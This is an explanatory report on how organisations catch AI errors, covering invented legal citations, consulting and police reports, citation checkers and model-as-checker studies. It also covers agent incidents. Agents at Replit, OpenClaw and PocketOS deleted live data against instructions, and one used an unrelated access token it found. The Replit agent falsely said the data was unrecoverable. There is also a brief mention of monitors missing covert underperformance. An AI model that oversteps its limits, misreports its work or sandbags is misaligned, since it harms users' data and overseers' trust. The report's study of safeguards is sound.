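The airline's lawyers then told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and the signer forwarded their brief to his colleague without reading it. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the signer and his colleague filed excerpts from the invented decisions. The excerpts looked real at a glance because they had judges' names and docket numbers, but Castel called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish".

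Such cases are now common. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,352 by April 2026 (Charlotin). According to the software vendor Vaquill (2026), it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 of the cases in the United States. The count therefore rose more than tenfold in 15 months. More people now use AI, opponents and judges may be looking harder, and some of the people filing these documents are not lawyers, so the increase does not show a tenfold rise in carelessness among lawyers.

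In an April 2026 incident, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case that included material invented by AI, although the firm knew of this risk. Its manual said that lawyers "must independently check all answers, case citations, and other information" from an AI program. Before using such tools, lawyers had to complete two training modules on how to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the firm tracked who had finished.

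Sullivan & Cromwell admitted two failures in its letter of apology to the court, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). Whoever prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy. The firm's general review of legal citations had then missed the AI errors, as well as others that people had apparently made. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the problem.

The firm did not say whether its citation reviewers had opened the sources. The corrections cover 21 paragraphs of the motion, and many of the errors would have been invisible to someone who read only the motion, such as a citation with the wrong volume, page and year.

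### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind its welfare penalties was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to the business news site CFO Dive. Deloitte's July 2025 report cited academic works that do not exist, and Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A welfare academic noticed errors in the references, and a journalist raised them with the department.

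In *Urgent response requested*, Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte to respond the same day. The letters that followed show that the department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. Deloitte conceded that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Its own policy required staff to tell the client about such use, and they had not done so.

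In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive accepted responsibility for a failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". She did not say which steps staff had missed. Formatting citations may have seemed too clerical to need a second look.

The invented references were convincing. On five pages, the report cited a nonexistent book about administrative justice in the welfare state by Lisa Burton Crawford, a real legal scholar. She had written a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, and blog posts with titles similar to the invented ones. A reader who knew her field might have found the citation reassuring. A library search would have exposed the error, but the department did not know that AI had been used on the references and so had no particular reason to search.

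### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised a safety advisory group in Birmingham about a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group considers the risks of large public events. In a report dated 24 October, the force said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023. Maccabi and West Ham have never played each other. According to Gizmodo, West Ham were playing the Greek team Olympiacos on the day of the supposed match.

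*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026), reports that someone at the force said the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told both the inspectors and a committee of MPs that nobody had used AI to prepare the report, and he later wrote to the MPs to correct this. Microsoft could not reproduce the error, so repeating the search would not have been a reliable way to check the claim.

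The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material. Cooke found that some of the report had not passed through it, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped to prepare the report. The most senior level of the force had apparently approved the report, but that approval could not replace a specialist checking the facts.

The AI error probably mattered less than news coverage suggested. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the exclusion of Maccabi's supporters to the false information. But on 16 October, eight days before the report, the advisory group had already recommended giving them no tickets. The error may still have contributed, because the group meant to reconsider the question with the report in hand, and Cooke believed that the force's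 inaccuracies would already have been in its commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. Most of the others exaggerated the violence around an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. For instance, the report said Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by pro-Palestinian demonstrators. Cooke attributed the force's one-sided presentation partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

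### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, according to Rogelberg (2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

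Amazon replied that it had introduced no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The outside reports do not settle the disagreement or show that anyone skipped an existing review, so the case is more useful for judging review as a remedy than as an example of skipped review.

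If Amazon's account is right, the AI's output already passed through a person before it affected the website, because an engineer read the advice and acted on it. A senior colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date, but might equally have found the advice sensible. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting one user's error spread further than it should have. This suggests an engineering control, in the form of a technical limit on how much a single change can affect.

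### What changed afterwards

The following table summarises the responses. The levels are inferences from the definitions in the hierarchy of controls.

| Case | Response | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Avianca lawyers | Court sanctions intended to deter repetition | Administrative |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | A fresh review of every filing in the case, and possible changes to training and review | Administrative |
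| Deloitte | A separate review of the report under the chief risk officer, and a partial refund | Administrative |
| West Midlands Police | Suspension of the AI tool, alongside an official review | Elimination, for as long as the suspension lasts |
| Amazon | Updated guidance, according to Amazon; "controlled friction" for critical systems, according to internal documents | Guidance is administrative; friction could be administrative or engineering |

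After a review rule failed, most of these organisations added more review, more training or a penalty. An accounting professor gave similar advice, telling CFO Dive that firms should train their staff and review AI output as if an intern had written it. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that a US federal appeals court has since made human review compulsory for filings that use AI.

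Penalties can make an administrative control work much better, as they did with the Norwegian rule on eye protection, but there the employer could see at once who was not wearing glasses. A client cannot easily tell from a finished report whether someone checked the references. Rishniw demanded the return of A$97,587, about 22% of the original contract value, only after an outsider had found the errors.

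Amazon's "controlled friction" is hard to classify. NDTV, repeating a Business Insider account, described temporary safety practices for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The friction is another review rule if it consists of extra approvals, but an engineering control if it is software that blocks risky changes or releases them to a few customers first.

Only the police used elimination, the top control in the hierarchy, when they suspended Copilot. Elimination is the most reliable control for the hazard it removes, but suspending Copilot earlier would have prevented only one of the eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. Having the intelligence staff review the whole report might have caught several, whether a person or a machine had introduced them.

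The later reviews also showed that people could find the errors when they looked. Sullivan & Cromwell's lead lawyer learned of the problem on a Thursday evening. By Saturday the firm had rechecked every filing in the case and found further minor mistakes that it did not attribute to AI. Deloitte corrected the references and the faulty summary of the court case in its second review, but maintained that its findings still stood. These reviewers had an advantage over the first ones because they knew there were errors to find.

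### Deadlines, shared responsibility and convincing errors

Deadlines were tight in several of the cases. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion asked for emergency relief, and the police had eight days to write their report, amid public criticism of the first decision. Neither organisation blamed haste, so it is only a reasonable guess that haste contributed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer did mention haste, saying he had received the brief, which contained invented authorities, at the last minute. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had violated professional conduct rules, but sanctioned only the other two.

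The Delaware and Avianca cases also show that the person who signs a document may not be the one who did the research. The signer knows the local court or has the right licence, and each person can assume that the other checked the citations. At Deloitte, responsibility was unclear in a different way, because the department had approved AI for one task without knowing that Deloitte was using it for others. A rule requiring human review solves this problem only if it specifies who must review and what they must check.

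The errors looked like competent work. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that academic reviewers used to treat clear prose and thorough description as signs of careful research, which was harmless while writing well took effort. AI has made good prose easy to produce, so those signs no longer separate good papers from bad ones. Lawyers and officials probably rely on similar signs, such as a properly formatted footnote, which used to suggest that someone had consulted the source.

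False descriptions of real sources are harder to catch than invented sources. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist, removed the quotation marks, and left the inaccurate description of the cases in place. Because the cases were real, someone had to read them to find the error. The lawyer headed the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

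The Deloitte report similarly gave a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney the wrong title and cited it in support of a principle of software design. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article was an argument against excessive welfare conditions. A reviewer who corrected the title without reading the article would have made a misleading reference look sound.

In several of these cases, the simplest explanation is that nobody opened the source. Psychological causes such as automation bias may have made the incidents worse, but they apply only when someone does the check.

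### More code, less review and no rise in reversions

High volume can also lead people to review less, and the best measurements of volume come from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product. The monthly average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of at least about 1.5 times to AI.

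The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of human reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept up their usual amount of detailed review and approved more of the rest without close reading, though a reviewer can also read good code carefully and approve it without commenting. The shares and the growth in volume together imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests had no human review.

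He and colleagues found no sign that this decline in human review led to more reversions, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reversions fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company, and their share did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. If human review had been preventing many failures, a decline this large should have caused trouble, so these results are evidence against the idea that less human review soon leads to visible failures.

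Reversions are a limited measure of quality because somebody must first notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. A crash on the checkout page will probably lead to a reversion, but an undiscovered security flaw will not, and neither will code that works today but that nobody at the company understands. Code review also spreads knowledge among colleagues, which a count of reversions does not measure.

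The number of failures, which is what customers experience, can also rise while the share of changes that fail drops. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversions. There were also 2.6 times as many bug fixes, although the researchers could not tell whether these repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of older defects.

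The steady reversion rate has several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Human reviewers may never have caught many of the errors that lead to reversions, or the company may have sent its safer changes through the lighter process. Defects may also be building up unseen. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they note that reversion rates miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. To distinguish between these explanations, the company would need experts to examine a random sample of accepted changes, some with human review and some without.

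The company deliberately moved much of the checking to software, and late in the study it began to let software approve some changes, so it did not break a review rule in the way that Sullivan & Cromwell or Deloitte did. The AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get through than comparable changes and drew slightly more comments. The company handled the extra work by letting changes bypass human reviewers. Its headline measure of merged pull requests did not show the extra work or the bypassing.

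### What incident lists leave out

The legal, consulting and police cases all come from records of failure, which are a poor guide to how often review works. Courts don't write opinions about invented citations that lawyers delete before filing, so Charlotin's list can't show what share of them review catches. The list also omits fake citations that were filed but never noticed. Charlotin states that the total number in court filings is necessarily larger than his list, and he told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were many more.

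Lists that draw on the press are also biased toward errors that interest journalists. The AI Incident Database, which records the West Midlands error, notes that a separate monitor run by the OECD automatically collects incidents from news sources. An invented football match in a controversy about antisemitism is much more likely to get into that monitor than a wrong date in a routine police memo.

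Courts probably provide so many cases because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check every citation, as the airline's lawyers did in the Avianca case and Boies Schiller did in the bankruptcy. Most consulting reports and internal memos have no opponent to check them, so a low number of known errors in them is weak evidence of accuracy. Outsiders exposed the errors in the legal and consulting cases, but internal review may still work in other cases, since an error that colleagues catch in time rarely becomes an incident.

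The Avianca order contains a rare record of a check that worked, though only after filing. The lawyers who represented the sanctioned firm accidentally listed three of the invented cases as authorities in their own brief, then noticed the mistake and promptly corrected it. The mistake is on the public record because Castel mentioned it in a footnote.

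## Preventing and catching errors in text without a reviewer

Searching for the cited sources would have exposed the invented ones in several of the legal and consulting incidents. Software can run that search on every document, however busy the staff are. Such an automated check is an engineering control, which ranks below elimination and substitution.

### Doing without the model

New York City tried several weaker measures before it took down its MyCity chatbot, which it released in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. When reporters tested the chatbot in 2024, its answers suggested that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that Eric Adams, then the mayor, acknowledged the problems but kept the chatbot running, with a notice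 telling visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice". The city also improved some of the chatbot's answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions it would answer. In early 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and the city removed it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

The notice was never likely to help much, because the chatbot existed to tell people what the law allowed, and anyone who heeded the warning had little reason to ask it anything. Withdrawing the chatbot also had drawbacks. Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build, and business owners now have to search the city's website, where they can also misread a rule. The loss seems small for questions that official pages already answer.

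In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, with some exceptions. One editor told 404 Media that reports of problems with such text had been overwhelming the people who handle them (*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

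The ban is meant as elimination, but it works like an administrative control because anyone can still paste in a model's text, and a volunteer then has to notice it. By contrast, New York's chatbot cannot give bad advice once the city has switched it off.

An organisation can also eliminate a model's answers on selected topics, which removes the right answers along with the wrong ones. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes a federal chatbot that at first contradicted some of the president's false claims, including one about the 2020 election. Within days of its launch, it had stopped addressing certain political questions, so users lost accurate answers. The reason for the change is not known.

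### Replacing new text with something safer

The benefits office's approved paragraphs are one kind of substitution. Direct quotation is another, and software can enforce it by rejecting any passage that does not appear word for word in the source. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) prepared a test of citation checkers by having a model pick out case names, quotations and legal claims from real court briefs, then keeping only text that matched the original exactly. This check keeps out invented sentences, but the model can still choose a misleading one, such as a court's summary of an argument that the court went on to reject.

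A weaker form of substitution replaces the model's memory with a search. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a connector that lets AI assistants look up cases in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions run by the American non-profit Free Law Project. The cases are then more likely to be real, but the model still writes the description of what each case decided, and that description can still be wrong.

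For calculations, an ordinary program is the safer replacement. The benefits office could pass a claimant's earnings and dates to a program that applies the formula and inserts the result in the letter. The same inputs would always give the same amount, and staff could test the program on worked examples. The program would still give a wrong amount if a model had misread the earnings on a payslip, and a mistake in the formula would affect every claimant it applied to. Michigan's fraud-detection system was not a language model, so replacing a language model with older software does not by itself make a decision safe.

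### Looking up every citation

An American case citation such as 576 U.S. 644 gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* explains how software can check such citations automatically. The user submits up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages. The program finds everything that looks like a case citation and corrects small variations, such as "US" for "U.S.". It then looks up each one among about 18 million citations and reports whether it found one match, several or none.

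The lookup doesn't block documents, so the organisation's own software has to hold back any that contain an unmatched citation. The service looks up at most 250 citations per request and marks the rest as unchecked, so software that blocks only the "not found" results would let an invented 251st citation through. The service also skips citations to statutes and law journals.

Checking that a citation's numbers match a real case is also not enough, because the case name may be wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, where the case is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Software can compare the cited name with the name the lookup returns, but it may reject a real citation if the name is written differently. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a reporter tried a commercial tool and found that it caught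 the invented citations but also rejected real ones, some because the brief had abbreviated a party's name.

Gaps in the database cause more false alarms. Liu and colleagues took almost 28,000 citations from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The lookup failed to find about 10% of them, mostly because the missing ones used the numbering systems of paid databases such as Westlaw.

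Whether a 10% false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how many citations are wrong. Liu and colleagues also asked eight versions of ChatGPT's underlying models to draft legal documents, and counted the citations that were invented or had the wrong case name. These made up around 25% of citations for the earliest models and 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. At GPT-5.1's rate, 1,000 citations would include about 66 bad ones. If the lookup flagged all 66 and also failed to find 10% of the 934 correct ones, nearly six in ten of its flags would be false alarms. That proportion would be higher with a more accurate model.

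Someone has to clear those flags. The software could require a copy of the decision from a recognised database, so that a hurried lawyer can't dismiss a flag with a click. A copy from anywhere else might not be enough, since the lawyers in the Avianca case gave the court excerpts from decisions that did not exist.

Checkers for academic references show a similar trade-off. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five tools on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or otherwise faulty:

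| Tool | Faulty references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

All but seven of the faulty references came from a single document, so the tools might rank differently on another set. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to problems such as misread references in PDF files and gaps in the databases. Cleaning up the references can prevent many failed matches. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), researchers matched 95.1% of references from scientific papers on the first pass, then reduced the unmatched share to 1.54% by removing stray text and correcting titles. Even careful software wrongly flags some real references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that eight of 75 references its software had classed as invented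 were real.

A test that includes only fake references cannot show how often a checker rejects real ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that scores each reference and labels anything below 60 as likely to be invented. The researchers tested it only on 100 confirmed fakes, some of them assembled from parts of several real papers, so a program that rejected every reference would have received a perfect score.

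Despite their false alarms, these tools are useful because human reviewers are bad at spotting citations to nonexistent work. Badalova and Mayr note that final checks for a 2026 computational linguistics conference found such citations in more than 100 already accepted papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that simple title matching is enough to detect them, whereas a person working outside their own field has almost no chance of spotting them by eye.

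### What a lookup leaves for a person

A lookup can prove that a case exists, but not that the case supports the claim in front of it. Hicks sorts legal errors by what can catch them, and Liu and colleagues measured how many of the errors they planted in excerpts from briefs were found by GPT-5 when it could search CourtListener and the web. Put together, their findings look like this:

| Error | What can expose it | Share GPT-5 caught |
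|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Citation lookup | 100% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | Comparing the name with the record | 97% |
| The quotation has altered words | Searching the text of the decision | 83% |
| The case does not support the claim | Reading the decision | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | An edition with official page numbers | 18% |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks later rulings | Not tested |
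| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the case | Not tested |

GPT-5 did badly on page numbers mainly because free databases do not include them, so a better model using the same databases would have the same problem. The 84% for unsupported claims is more encouraging, and newer models may do better. But only 48% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error, although the researchers had planted errors in half the excerpts from briefs. In ordinary work, where errors are rarer, a larger share of its flags would be wrong. GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 steps on more than a third of the excerpts, even though a typical excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000.

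A person therefore still has to read the cases. The lookup saves them from searching for cases that do not exist. However, LawDroid's tool labels each citation it finds "valid" in green, and a tired reader could easily take that to mean that the case supports the argument.

Suppose a set of drafts contains 60 citations to nonexistent cases and 40 to real cases that do not support the claim, and reviewers notice 70% of each. Without a lookup, they miss 30 errors. With a lookup that removes all 60 citations to nonexistent cases, they miss 12. If the lookup's green marks made reviewers so complacent that they noticed only 40% of the remaining errors, they would still miss only 24. Their detection rate would have to fall below 25% before they missed more errors with the lookup than without it.

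Those remaining errors often matter most. A court can quickly check whether a cited case exists, but a plausible misreading of a real case may influence its decision.

### Fixed formats and tests for code

A fixed format limits what a model can put in each field of its output. The benefits office might want a decision, a reason and a payment date for each claim. A programmer lists the permitted values for each field, such as the reasons for refusal that the regulations allow. The software then prevents the model from producing anything else, or rejects an invalid answer and prompts the model again.

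As with approved paragraphs, the model can still pick the wrong entry. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested nine small models on whether they could detect unsupported statements in texts, allowing only "True" or "False" as answers. Every answer was valid, but the best model gave a faulty text a higher suspicion score than a sound one in only 79% to 91% of random pairs, depending on the dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

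A badly designed format can create a new hazard. If the list of decisions has no "unclear" option, the model has to give a definite answer in cases that a caseworker should see, and the record won't distinguish those cases from easy ones.

The usual technical check on generated code is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If they differ, the release software blocks the change. Passing shows only that the program gives the expected results on the tested inputs, and someone has to decide what those results should be. If a model misunderstands a request and then writes both the program and the tests, the program may pass every test and still not do what was requested.

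*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured a closely related problem in formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program should do. The researchers had models write several specifications for the same task and looked at pairs in which both were wrong. On one set of tasks, 25.2% of those pairs had the same wrong meaning. Writing the two specifications in different formal languages reduced this to 21.9%. On another set, it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Comparing two versions is worthwhile, but it will miss some misunderstandings even when the versions are in different languages.

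### Filters that learn from examples

Software can check some outputs against a database or a list, but no list can contain every insulting or misleading sentence. To catch these, developers train a classifier, a program that learns from examples that people have labelled. It scores each new output, and the software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of AI safeguards, recommends blocking or cleaning insecure output before it reaches users or other software. Ji and colleagues report that filters for toxic language make models' outputs less toxic, but that reading and labelling the large amounts of harmful text needed to train these filters often damages the labellers' mental health.

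Training can make a program much better at finding statements that a source document does not support. *SIRIN* (2026) tested such programs. On summaries, one small language model scored 64.2 without special training and 91.8 with it, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The choice of measure can make a useless filter look good. Another classifier in the same tests scored 49.0 on texts written from tables of data, which is no better than guessing. But it scored 78.3 on F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. If about 64% of the texts contained errors, a filter that flagged every text would get about the same F1 score.

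High accuracy can be misleading when errors are rare. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of replies from a mental-health chatbot, one detection method was 86% to 90% accurate but caught no false statements because it passed every reply. Judges built on GPT models missed 90.7% of the false statements, and the same approach missed 98.4% in a different set of replies. OpenAI's o3 caught every reply that left out something important, but it raised more than four false alarms for each one it caught. An office buying a filter should therefore ask how many errors it catches and how many good letters it blocks, preferably when tested on the office's own letters.

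### A second model as the checker

The experiments with AI judges described earlier compared the judges only with one another. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

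GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, so the results do not establish that a checker from another company catches errors the first model cannot. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and it still missed more than four in ten. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than Claude reviewing alone. Incomplete records of Claude's reviews also make the comparison less certain. Because the errors were planted, the experiment did not test whether Claude is especially likely to miss mistakes it makes itself.

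Other evidence also suggests that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. Using a more capable model as the checker may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each company's more capable models.

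Errors that models share are hard to detect by comparing their outputs. Software can send a letter to a caseworker whenever two models disagree, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models with the same consistent error don't contradict each other. The software would therefore not send the caseworker the letters with that error.

A checker can also become less accurate than the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors*, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They underrated models that were more accurate, because they marked correct answers as wrong. If an office upgrades the model that drafts its letters but keeps the old checker, it could therefore see more false alarms even though the letters have improved.

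Developers also use automated monitors to watch for misconduct by their own models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. *Correlated Errors* recommends testing each combination of model and judge against answers that people have verified. For the benefits office, that would mean having experienced caseworkers decide a sample of claims themselves, and repeating the test whenever either model changes.

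## Agents that act: instructions, approval prompts and technical limits

A letter with a mistake in it does no harm until someone sends it, so a caseworker or a program has time to check it. But an agent's wrong output can take effect within seconds.

### From text to action

Developers turn a language model into an agent by putting it inside a program that gives it access to tools, such as a command line, a mail account or a database. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task is finished. Many tools also need a credential, such as an access token, which is a string of characters that works like a key. The service that receives the request does whatever the token permits, usually without detecting whether a person or a model sent the request.

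Before the work starts, a person can give the agent instructions and decide which tools and credentials it gets. While it works, they can approve its requests one at a time, or watch and stop it if something goes wrong. Afterwards, they can undo any damage if the service allows it.

Of these safeguards, only limits on tools and credentials don't rely on the model to comply or a person to pay attention. In three well-documented incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent deleted data despite instructions that should have prevented it.

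### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. He declared a freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of project rules also required the agent to show every proposed change and get permission before making it. SaaStr, the software business community Lemkin founded, later recounted that he repeated his warnings eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran a database command that wiped live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

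Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). The agent's account is less reliable. It wrote that it had "panicked" when the database looked empty, but such an explanation is newly generated text, not a record of what caused the action. The agent also wrote that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin then recovered it. Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes (The Stack, 2025).

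The freeze existed only as an instruction. According to SaaStr, the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, and Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. With separate databases, the same command would have wiped only test data.

Replit began separating the databases within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads its data from a read-only copy. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, any changes the agent made to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one, which can remove columns that contain data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, so at that point the protection again depends on the user reading a prompt.

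### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the rest of her instruction as "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began clearing the inbox anyway. Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut it down. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that speakers discussed the incident on the main stage of a technology conference the following week.

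Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She believes her real inbox was too big for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When the window fills up, the program condenses the earlier conversation, a step called compaction. She thinks this step removed her instruction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, an instruction typed into the chat can be lost this way, but one saved in the agent's memory file survives.

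This explanation is plausible but unproven. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" (Landymore, *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*). That reply does not refute her theory, because her question had just mentioned the instruction. Yue had also tried to delete every standing instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The agent's message mentioned hundreds of trashed and archived emails, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them, and mail services often keep trashed messages for a while.

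Whatever the cause, Yue's mail would have been safe if the agent had been able to read it but not move or delete it, and read access was all the agent needed to make suggestions. She also lacked a dependable way to stop it remotely. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware, but her messages contained other words. A stop command that requires exact wording is of little use in an emergency, because a panicking user may not remember it.

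### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test system. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what followed. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request. Within nine seconds it had deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

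Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited destructive steps unless the user asked for them. The morning after the agent deleted PocketOS's database, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" among the consequences, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

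Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane, who had created it to manage web addresses, says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do. A token limited to the test environment should not have worked on live data. But one for managing the live app's web addresses would have needed access to the live environment, and might still have allowed the deletion.

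They also disagree about the backups. According to the Railway documentation Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not been able to tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

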